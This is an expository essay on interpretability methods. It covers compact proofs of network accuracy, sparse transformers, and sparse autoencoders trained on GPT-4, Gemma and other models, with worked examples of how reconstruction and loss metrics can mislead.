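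Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results still went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have counted against it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, which is to use an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, with less computation than running every input. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. An explanation does well on this test if it proves a high minimum accuracy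 with little computation.

Wu and colleagues used a procedure with four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the ideal network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Find the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

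The procedure can't overstate the network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A false explanation produces an ideal network that is far from the real one, which lowers the accuracy that the procedure can guarantee.

An unexplained component can reduce the guarantee to zero, in which case the guarantee is called vacuous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal network prefers the right answer by a margin of 10, and all the differences that researchers understand could shift the scores by at most 4, so the guarantee holds. Suppose the real network also has a component that nobody understands. It shifts the scores by about 1 in practice, but the only limit that researchers can calculate without heavy computation is 12. They then have to allow for a total shift of 16, which is more than the margin. If the margin is the same for every input, they can't guarantee the right answer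 for any input, even though the network never makes a mistake.

Gross and colleagues call their version of the test "pessimal ablation" because it replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage. This makes it much harsher than mean or resampling ablation.

Small gaps in an explanation can also compound. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices, each close to a much simpler matrix. Replacing the whole product with a simple one causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up,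 which would make this problem a serious obstacle for larger models.

### What the proofs guaranteed

The networks in the first study receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers' short explanation is that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. They trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and tried 102 ways of turning the explanation into a proof. The table gives averages for a few of the 102.

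| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its separate paths, then check only simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses the attention head | 63.3% | 2 million |
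| The same simplification, with a cruder limit on what it leaves out | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The second proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because the researchers showed that a network that gets those right also gets the related longer combinations right. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

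After that, the guarantees fall quickly. The networks are just as accurate in the last row as in the first, so the loss comes from gaps in the explanation and slack in the proof. The last two rows show the slack, because they differ mainly in how the researchers bound the leftover part. The quality of the explanation still matters, since among proofs that simplified the attention scores in the same way, the guarantees were usually higher for networks where the simplification was more accurate.

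Gross and colleagues could not shorten one stage. They had found that the head copies the number it attends to, but they didn't know how its weights do this, so they had to multiply out the matrices in full.

For group multiplication, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
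| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Almost none of the networks had a guarantee near the average of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them and close to zero for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found another 45 networks that departed from their account. In some, the vector a wasn't the same for all pairs, and in others some pairs were missing. The remaining 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which means the departing networks contributed practically nothing to the overall average. About ten of these 55 therefore fell short of 95% despite showing no obvious departure.

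The coset account gave a vacuous guarantee for every network, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier accounts had described. Someone who checked only for those properties would have concluded that the explanation held for every network, including the half that nobody could explain.

The earlier accounts may still have explained something. Wu and colleagues designed the coset proof, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof. Wu and colleagues said they understood roughly half of their own networks, whereas earlier researchers had claimed a full explanation of modular addition.

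Saving a second and a half on a toy network has no practical value. A guarantee would be valuable for a language model, which can't be run on every possible input. But the networks in these studies have one layer, and their tasks have exact right answers that researchers can write down in advance.

### Training networks to be easier to explain

Researchers can also change the network itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero. Each part of these models connects to only a few others, so there are fewer paths to explain. The resulting circuits are small enough to inspect by hand, though they still fall short of the causal scrubbing standard.

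Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted the activations instead. Their five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at any position, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Descriptions of these neurons written by another language model predicted their activity on new text with 87% accuracy. The same method reached 61% on an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and guessing would give 50%. However, the ordinary model needs only an eighth as many neurons.

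The researchers looked for circuits behind 16 predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They added neurons one at a time and measured the probability of the predicted word in two ways. For faithfulness, they zeroed every neuron outside the circuit and divided the resulting probability by the intact model's. For what they call completeness, they zeroed the neurons in the circuit instead and computed the same ratio, so a lower number is better. This completeness test is weaker than the original one for the GPT-2 circuit and closer to the version Chen and colleagues used.

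For "eat", a circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96. Removing it cut the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. Some of the circuit's neurons respond to particular words, one represents hunger, and others promote verbs.

With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, but only 11 met the completeness threshold of leaving no more than 20% of the original probability. Ten circuits met both criteria.

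| Predicted word | Faithfulness at 20 neurons | Probability left after removing the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| better | 1.00 | 0.3% |
| eat | 1.01 | 14% |
| chase | 1.11 | 34% |
| mirror | 1.00 | 63% |
| door | 0.91 | 71% |

The circuit for "mirror" is faithful but incomplete, which measuring faithfulness alone would not show. Three neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.96, but removing them left 91% of the probability in place, and even a circuit of 50 neurons didn't reach the completeness threshold. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has redundant pathways to the same word, even though its neurons were made to specialise. These pathways are the OR gates that also make the GPT-2 circuit incomplete.

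The circuits are less compact than they appear. A median of 12 of the model's 40,960 neurons was enough for a faithfulness of 0.95. But only 40 neurons can be active at any position, so it is fairer to compare the 12 with the few hundred that can be active across a ten-word prompt. The test also zeroes only MLP neurons, leaving every attention head working. Each circuit covers only the prediction of one word after one prompt. These are good partial explanations of single predictions, and the researchers don't claim to have explained the whole model.

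The sparse model may be more useful for checking other methods, because its neurons provide a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one of its MLPs. They gave the autoencoder exactly as many features as the layer has neurons and allowed eight to be active at once, so it could in principle have recovered the neurons perfectly. It reconstructed nearly all of the layer's output, with a normalised squared error of 0.038, but mostly failed to find the neurons. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest feature was only 0.47, where 1 is an exact match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71.

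## A sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4

Researchers can write out formulas for a one-layer network that adds numbers, but not for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. In 2024 a team at OpenAI attempted the more modest task of listing what GPT-4 represents at one point between its layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on the model's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's output in place of the real activations. This recovered 98.2% of the loss on the scale used in earlier SAE papers. The team preferred to compare the result with models trained using less computing power, and by that measure GPT-4 with the substitution predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

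### How an SAE works

Individual neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap. An SAE is meant to separate them by representing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which it learns from examples.

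*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI version with two equations, where x is the activation vector at one token and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b from x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc. This gives one number for each feature.
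2. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder gives each feature a direction, which is a column of W_dec. It multiplies the directions of the surviving features by their numbers, adds them up and adds b back.
4. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared distance between x and x̂ as small as possible.

As a toy example, suppose the activation vector has two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, so for the vector (5, 3) it gives the features the values 5, 3 and 5.8. If k is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the last feature, and the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.64, 3.48). The squared error is 0.36, about 1% of the squared length of the original vector.

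Older SAEs use a ReLU and add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the total activation of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active, so the reconstruction is too weak. TopK avoids this shrinkage by fixing k instead of using the penalty.

Many features in large SAEs also stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures, and they note that an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features had only 12 million live ones. They reduced the problem by initializing each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, and by training dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead after training on 40 billion tokens.

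### Splicing the SAE into GPT-4

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model still works. In the toy example, a later layer might depend on the difference between the two numbers. That difference falls from 2 to 1.16, a drop of 42%, even though the squared error is only 1%. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the effect on GPT-4's predictions. They ran the model up to a layer five-sixths of the way through, replaced the residual stream there with the SAE's reconstruction, and ran the remaining layers.

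This is a demanding place for a replacement, since everything the earlier layers pass to the later ones goes through it. But the test covers less than "an explanation of GPT-4" suggests. The first five-sixths of the network run as usual, and the SAE only re-encodes their output. A perfect score would mean that the features carry all the information the last layers need, but it wouldn't explain how GPT-4 computed those features or what the last layers do with them. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

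### How 98.2% and 10% can both be true

The 98.2% figure uses zero ablation as its reference. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so the reference loss is very high.

Researchers discussing SAE scores online worked through an example in which a model has a loss of 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zero ablation.

(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) ≈ 91%

A model that chose at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, so a loss of 13 is worse than random guessing. With the SAE, the typical probability of the right token falls from about 13.5% to 5%.

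Converting these losses to training compute (the number of calculations spent on training) requires a scaling curve, which gives the loss that models of one family reach with different amounts of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve is

L = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.15)

where C is compute as a share of the full model's. The 1.5 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The last column keeps the zero-ablation loss of 13.

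| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.91 | 91.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.49 | 86.4% |

The second row closely resembles the GPT-4 result, although the real losses and curve were surely different. A model can lose the benefit of nine-tenths of its training compute and still score 98% because the scale runs up to a loss of 13. On this curve, the SAE with a loss of 3 takes the model back to about 1/1,500 of its compute but still scores 91%. Nobody would say that GPT-2 explains 90% of GPT-4, yet one commenter guessed that it would recover around 90% of GPT-4's loss on the zero-ablation scale.

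The table also shows why equal steps in loss aren't equal steps in capability. The first tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 0.21, and the fourth raises it by 0.58. A rise of 0.2 from a loss of 2.0 therefore corresponds to cutting compute by about nine-tenths, while the same rise from 3.5 corresponds to cutting it by about half. Models learn common words and phrases early, which lowers the loss quickly. Later improvements come from rarer and harder predictions, which barely change the average loss. An SAE could therefore preserve the easy predictions and lose much of what makes GPT-4 better than its predecessors, while hardly raising the loss.

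Gao and colleagues write that with zero ablation as the baseline, "even very poorly explaining the behavior can result in high scores". They report the 10% in the main text and give the 98.2% only in a footnote, "for completeness". Anyone who quotes the 98.2% as OpenAI's estimate of how much of GPT-4 it understands is using the figure that the team advised against.

But 10% isn't the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains either. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can do most of what the full model does, so the figure could make the SAE sound worse than it is. The figure is also based only on the two models' average loss. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted might correctly state rare facts that the smaller model never learned, and fail at tasks the smaller model does easily.

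### Finding the right scaling curve

Researchers call this measure effective compute. Converting a loss to effective compute requires training or finding smaller models of the same kind, measuring their losses on the same text and fitting a curve. OpenAI was in a good position to do this because Gao and colleagues had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, on which they also trained SAEs.

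Most research groups have no such series for the model they study. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on another kind of SAE, defended its use of zero ablation mainly as consistent with Anthropic's earlier work. He added that zero ablation was easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires choosing text to average over. The updated version of the paper gives all the raw losses so that readers can rescale them. Conmy considered effective compute a useful alternative but not a replacement, because nobody can calculate it from the SAE alone.

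Conmy also objected that effective compute doesn't transfer well between parts of a model. An SAE on an attention layer hardly affects the loss, one on an MLP layer affects it more, and one on the residual stream affects it most. Someone pointed out in reply that every score based on reconstruction has this problem, since some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection.

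The problem is at least as large for zero ablation. In an invented example of this, two SAEs are trained on the same model, whose normal loss is 2.0.

| What the SAE replaces | Loss with SAE | Loss with zero ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP layer | 2.06 | 2.30 | 80% |
| The residual stream | 2.20 | 13.00 | 98% |

The SAE with the lower score does less than a third as much damage as the other. Its score is lower because zeroing one MLP layer leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, which makes the reference much harder to beat. A reader who compares scores from two papers without checking where in the model each SAE is applied can easily rank the SAEs in the wrong order.

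Even with a curve, the conversion is imprecise. On the invented curve above, a loss of 2.15 corresponds to 17% of the compute and a loss of 2.25 to 7%, so a small error in either the loss or the curve changes the answer a lot. The two best-known studies of scaling, usually called Kaplan and Chinchilla, gave conflicting advice on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. They also reported different relationships between compute and loss, so the result of a conversion could depend on which published curve it uses. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) addresses both differences.

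According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws exist only for the relationship between a model's size, the amount of data from one fixed source and the loss on that same kind of data. Developers of newer models have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, among other things. Effective compute, as Gao and colleagues define it, doesn't capture what those add, so an SAE could harm a recent model's abilities more or less than the conversion suggests.

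### What other SAE studies report

Anthropic's first large SAE paper, from 2023, also used zero ablation, as Gao and colleagues note. A later Anthropic study, *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* by Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, made no claim about coverage. They trained SAEs on a four-layer transformer in 2024 and wrote that they had no gold-standard way to judge the result. As a proxy, they used the SAE's training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty. This loss is suitable for choosing between two SAEs on the same layer, but it doesn't measure how much of the model either one covers.

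Later studies haven't settled on one measure. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) replaces zero ablation with a reference of twice the original loss. In the example with losses of 2 and 3, the reference becomes 4 and the score falls from 91% to 50%. This measure is stricter and easy to compute, though setting the score's zero point at double the loss is arbitrary. The paper uses the score mainly to compare SAEs at the same depth in a model, which seems sensible.

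*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeats the compute equivalent and uses the GPT-4 result to show how much inserting an SAE degrades the model's performance. It proposes adapting the language model to the SAE to shrink the gap in loss. A smaller gap would help someone who wants to run the adapted model and inspect it through the SAE, but it isn't evidence that the features explain more of the original model, because the adaptation changes the model.

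Even the share of variance explained has more than one definition. A researcher who compared their own figures with those from SAEBench, a common set of SAE tests, got nonsensical results because the formulas differed. The usual definition divides the total error by the total variance. SAEBench and SAELens, a popular software package, used a formula closer to an average of separate ratios, which gives extra weight to activations near the mean. The faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 similarly depended on whether researchers averaged before or after dividing.

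An SAE may even score well on these tests without learning much. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. The scores still measure reconstruction or prediction, but they are weak evidence that the SAE's directions are the ones the model uses.

### Is a lossy dictionary good enough?

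The strongest criticism in the online discussion was that people outside the field don't realise how bad the scores are. The critic guessed that most SAEs would leave a model with 1% to 10% of its effective compute, or less, but found most papers' scores hard to convert into that measure. The best reported result they knew of was the GPT-4 SAE's 10%. These figures are for a single SAE at a single layer. Tracing a computation from feature to feature requires SAEs at several layers, and the damage could add up.

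One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, for example, raised the model's loss from about 3.3 to just under 3.6, which their developer considered pretty good. A commenter replied that 0.3 was roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison gives a better sense of the damage than a percentage would, but, as the critics had pointed out elsewhere, the same difference in loss doesn't correspond to the same amount of compute in different model families at different losses.

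Several replies accepted that effective compute is the better scale but still thought SAEs could be useful. One argued that a low score across all text doesn't matter if the features explain a particular task well. Suppose GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some task. An explanation that recovers 80% of GPT-4's performance on it must have captured something that GPT-3.5 lacks, regardless of the loss on ordinary text. I see no flaw in this argument, but a researcher who defends an SAE this way has to measure performance on that task, and can't cite the 98.2% or the 10% as support.

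Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that an SAE explains the model. Anyone can get one by dropping the sparsity rule and using the model's own neurons as the dictionary, which explains nothing. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite case, an SAE with unlimited features of which only one is active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation vector its own entry, but it would reveal no structure. Both are SAE versions of the hypothesis that everything in the model matters. A reconstruction score therefore needs to come with the number of active features and some evidence that people can say what the features mean. Gao and colleagues admit that many of their GPT-4 features still fire on unrelated things.

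How much the loss matters also depends on what the dictionary is for. In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks agrees with a description of SAEs as a neat technique for making "(partial) sense of activations", closer to a clustering algorithm than to a way of finding the model's true directions. He adds that many people had been excited about SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. A partial list can suggest hypotheses to test by other means, but it can't support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous feature, because that feature may be in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

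Researchers at Google DeepMind found a practical case where the missing part mattered. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts such as harmful intent in a user's request. On data unlike the training examples, probes trained on only the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information about the concept. Probes trained on about 20 selected SAE features did well on familiar data but also fell behind on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

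The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, is more mixed. A 2025 benchmark study concluded that even simple methods beat SAEs and that prompting worked much better than either. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that SAEs can outperform the simple methods. If that holds up, an SAE can be good for steering and poor for detection, and its loss score would not predict either result.

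Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in GPT-4's activations:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives about 0.24. Reaching 0.15 would take roughly half of GPT-4's compute, although this extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the curve. The constant 0.09 would remain however large the SAE became. Gao and colleagues suggest that it could be unstructured noise, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error in SAEs is predictable from the activations. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error when the number of active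 features is held constant.

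## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Experiments on smaller models mostly suggest that the error no larger SAE would remove is more than noise, contrary to what Gao and colleagues suggested, so an SAE that omits it may miss part of how the model works. SAE errors disturb a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size, and the part that larger SAEs don't remove still adds to the model's loss. In some models, the standard measure of the error also misses most of it.

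### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like noise. He used GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and SAEs with 32 times as many features. He ran the following comparison on 2 million tokens of text, one layer at a time.

1. Measure the distance between the real activation and the SAE's reconstruction.
2. Pick a random point at exactly the same distance from the real activation.
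3. Run the rest of the model from the reconstruction, and separately from the random point.
4. Measure the KL divergence between each set of predictions and the intact model's.

The SAE's reconstruction and the random point have the same squared error, so they would change the predictions about equally if only the size of an error mattered. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap for these SAEs, because replacing one layer's output is a much smaller change than replacing the whole stream.

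Gurnee ruled out two mundane explanations for why SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors do. The vectors SAEs reconstruct tend to be too short, but this didn't account for the gap. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might also push in similar directions and add up, whereas the random errors were independent. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the SAE error still changed the prediction there more than twice as much as the random one.

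Individual reconstructions varied a lot around these averages. When Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each, many did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but he found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were.

### Is random noise a fair comparison?

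A random error is a mild perturbation to compare against, because very little of it falls on the few directions that matter for a particular prediction. In 768 dimensions, on average only about 0.13% of its squared length lies along any given direction. Real activations probably differ from one another mainly along directions that the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore tried a more realistic baseline, which moves the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that SAE errors no longer look worse than this baseline.

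Sparse autoencoder errors seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. This undermines Gurnee's description of the errors as "pathological", but it doesn't make them harmless. The difference between two real activations contains information about the two texts that produced them, so an error with a similar effect is unlikely to be unstructured noise.

A commenter on the results also raised Chan and colleagues' objection to comparing full output distributions, which is that some of the differences may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to copy. But the commenter was torn, because a model that is confidently wrong may also be worth explaining. Someone replied that KL divergence mostly ignores tokens that the original model gave a low probability, so it already leaves out much of the uninteresting detail.

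The objection is partly valid for KL divergence, but it can't explain the whole result. Gurnee also measured the loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token, and SAE errors increased it two to four times as much as random errors did.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied these errors, which they call "dark matter". They used published SAEs for two families of language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and measured how much of the error they could predict by multiplying the activation by a single fixed matrix. They call the part this predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

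Suppose an activation has two numbers. An SAE with no feature for the second number always leaves it out, so its error is (0, 3) for the activation (5, 3) and (0, 4) for (2, 4). A matrix that keeps only the second number predicts these errors perfectly, so all of the error is linear. Now suppose the SAE has a feature for each number but can use only the feature for the larger one. Its error is (0, 3) for the first activation and (2, 0) for the second. The SAE leaves out whichever number is smaller, and no single matrix can predict that error for every activation, so some of the error is nonlinear.

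Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. A similar method predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. The matrix's predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original activations. The similarity would have been near 1 if the matrix were only correcting reconstructions that were too short.

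A matrix can predict an SAE's error without explaining it. For example, if an SAE always outputs zero, its error equals the activation, which a matrix can predict perfectly. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the matrix has nearly 13 million unlabeled entries. Adding its predictions to the reconstruction would lower the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but nobody would understand the model any better. The result does show that the error has structure, so it can't all be independent noise.

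### What happens as dictionaries grow

For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to SAEs with about 60 active features per token:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

Here W is the number of features in the dictionary. The nonlinear part stayed close to 0.122 at every dictionary size. The table shows what these two fits imply.

| Features in the dictionary | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part | Nonlinear share of the error |
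|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 39% |
| 131,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 49% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 66% |

All of the improvement from larger SAEs comes from lower linear error. Engels and colleagues think this is because larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones lacked, and a missing feature mostly produces linear error. Some linear error would remain even with unlimited features, perhaps because parts of the activation are too dense for any short list of features. Larger SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

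The last row extrapolates the trend far beyond any SAE anyone has tested. The trend is also less clear at other layers, where the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were few SAEs to compare. Allowing more active features per token also reduced the nonlinear part, but made the explanation less sparse.

Nonlinear error might also consist of missing features that are harder to predict. To check, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The squared length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict. These results fit the view that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the five-point difference is modest,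 and both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

Improving how an SAE chooses its features didn't help much either. The researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on neighbouring parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Using these outputs could slightly reduce the unexplained portion of feature graphs, in which error nodes represent what the SAEs missed.

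Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the SAE's added loss went away. Each part removed a share roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error perhaps removed slightly more than expected. In these models, nonlinear error therefore causes about half of the added loss when the two parts are equally large. Its share should grow with dictionary size, because the linear part shrinks while the nonlinear part stays about the same. Researchers don't yet know what the nonlinear error represents.

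### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

All these measurements of size depend on variance, which a few extreme activations can dominate. Suppose that 99 tokens out of 100 have activations 1 unit from the average, and the last is 100 units away. The last token contributes 10,000 to the sum of squared distances and the others contribute 99 in total, so one token accounts for 99% of the variance. An SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing that token well, even if it captures none of the variation among the others.

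Language models do have activations like this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied the effect in ten models. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce them, and they draw attention heads towards those tokens. In the middle layers tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most.

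Let s be this dominant direction's share of the variance. The total FVU is a weighted average:

total FVU = s × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − s) × (FVU outside it)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − s)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, s is 99.888% and the total FVU is 0.000370. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the variance. Outside the dominant direction, however, the FVU is

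0.000370 / (1 − 0.99888) ≈ 0.33

Both figures are correct. The SAE leaves out a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, but that variance is only about 0.1% of the total, so the omission barely affects the score. The total FVU is about 890 times smaller than the FVU outside the direction. In every model Delisle and Tan measured, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

A third of 0.1% can matter because the 0.1% outside the dominant direction held almost everything useful for the tasks Delisle and Tan tested. They trained simple classifiers on Qwen's activations to recognise things like the topic of a news story or the emotion in a text. The classifiers averaged 86.2% accuracy with the whole activation, 86.3% without the dominant direction, and 38.7% with only the dominant direction.

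Qwen also depends on the dominant direction. Replacing the position of its activations along that direction with the average raised its loss from 2.6 to 8.4. But the direction contains little information about what the text means, so reconstructing it doesn't show that an SAE has captured that meaning.

### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call a bypass, works in three steps.

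1. Measure each activation's position along the dominant direction, and subtract that component.
2. Train the SAE on what remains.
3. When inserting the reconstruction into the model, add the exact component back.

The model still receives the signal it needs, and the SAE can use all its features for the rest. In three of the tested models, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction at tokens with massive activations.

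| Model | Dominant direction's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside the direction | With the bypass | Added loss | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
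| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The bypass produced large gains in reconstruction only in Qwen, where it cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% and the added loss by 44%. In the other models tested, it reduced them by at most 5% and 11%. Even in Qwen, two-thirds of the improvement in reconstruction came from the 2% of tokens with massive activations, and the error on ordinary tokens fell by about 15%.

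Total FVU is also misleading with the bypass. The corrected Qwen SAE has a total FVU of 0.0002, which looks nearly perfect, but it misses 22% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Researchers have to report the variance missed outside that direction separately, with or without the bypass.

The correction had a much larger effect on which features look important. Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one raises the loss. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and checked whether the 50 top-ranked features in one SAE had close matches in another. In GPT-2, only about 5% did, compared with 47% of all features. With the bypass, the top-50 figure rose to 73%. Across the affected models, it rose from a range of 4% to 39.5% to a range of 73% to 99.5%.

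An SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. For example, features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1.6, 0), which lies entirely along the first direction. Removing one leaves 0.6 or −0.6 in the second direction, which neither the original activation nor the full reconstruction contained. The model's predictions get worse, so the removed feature looks important. Another SAE may build the same direction from a different pair, whose members look just as important.

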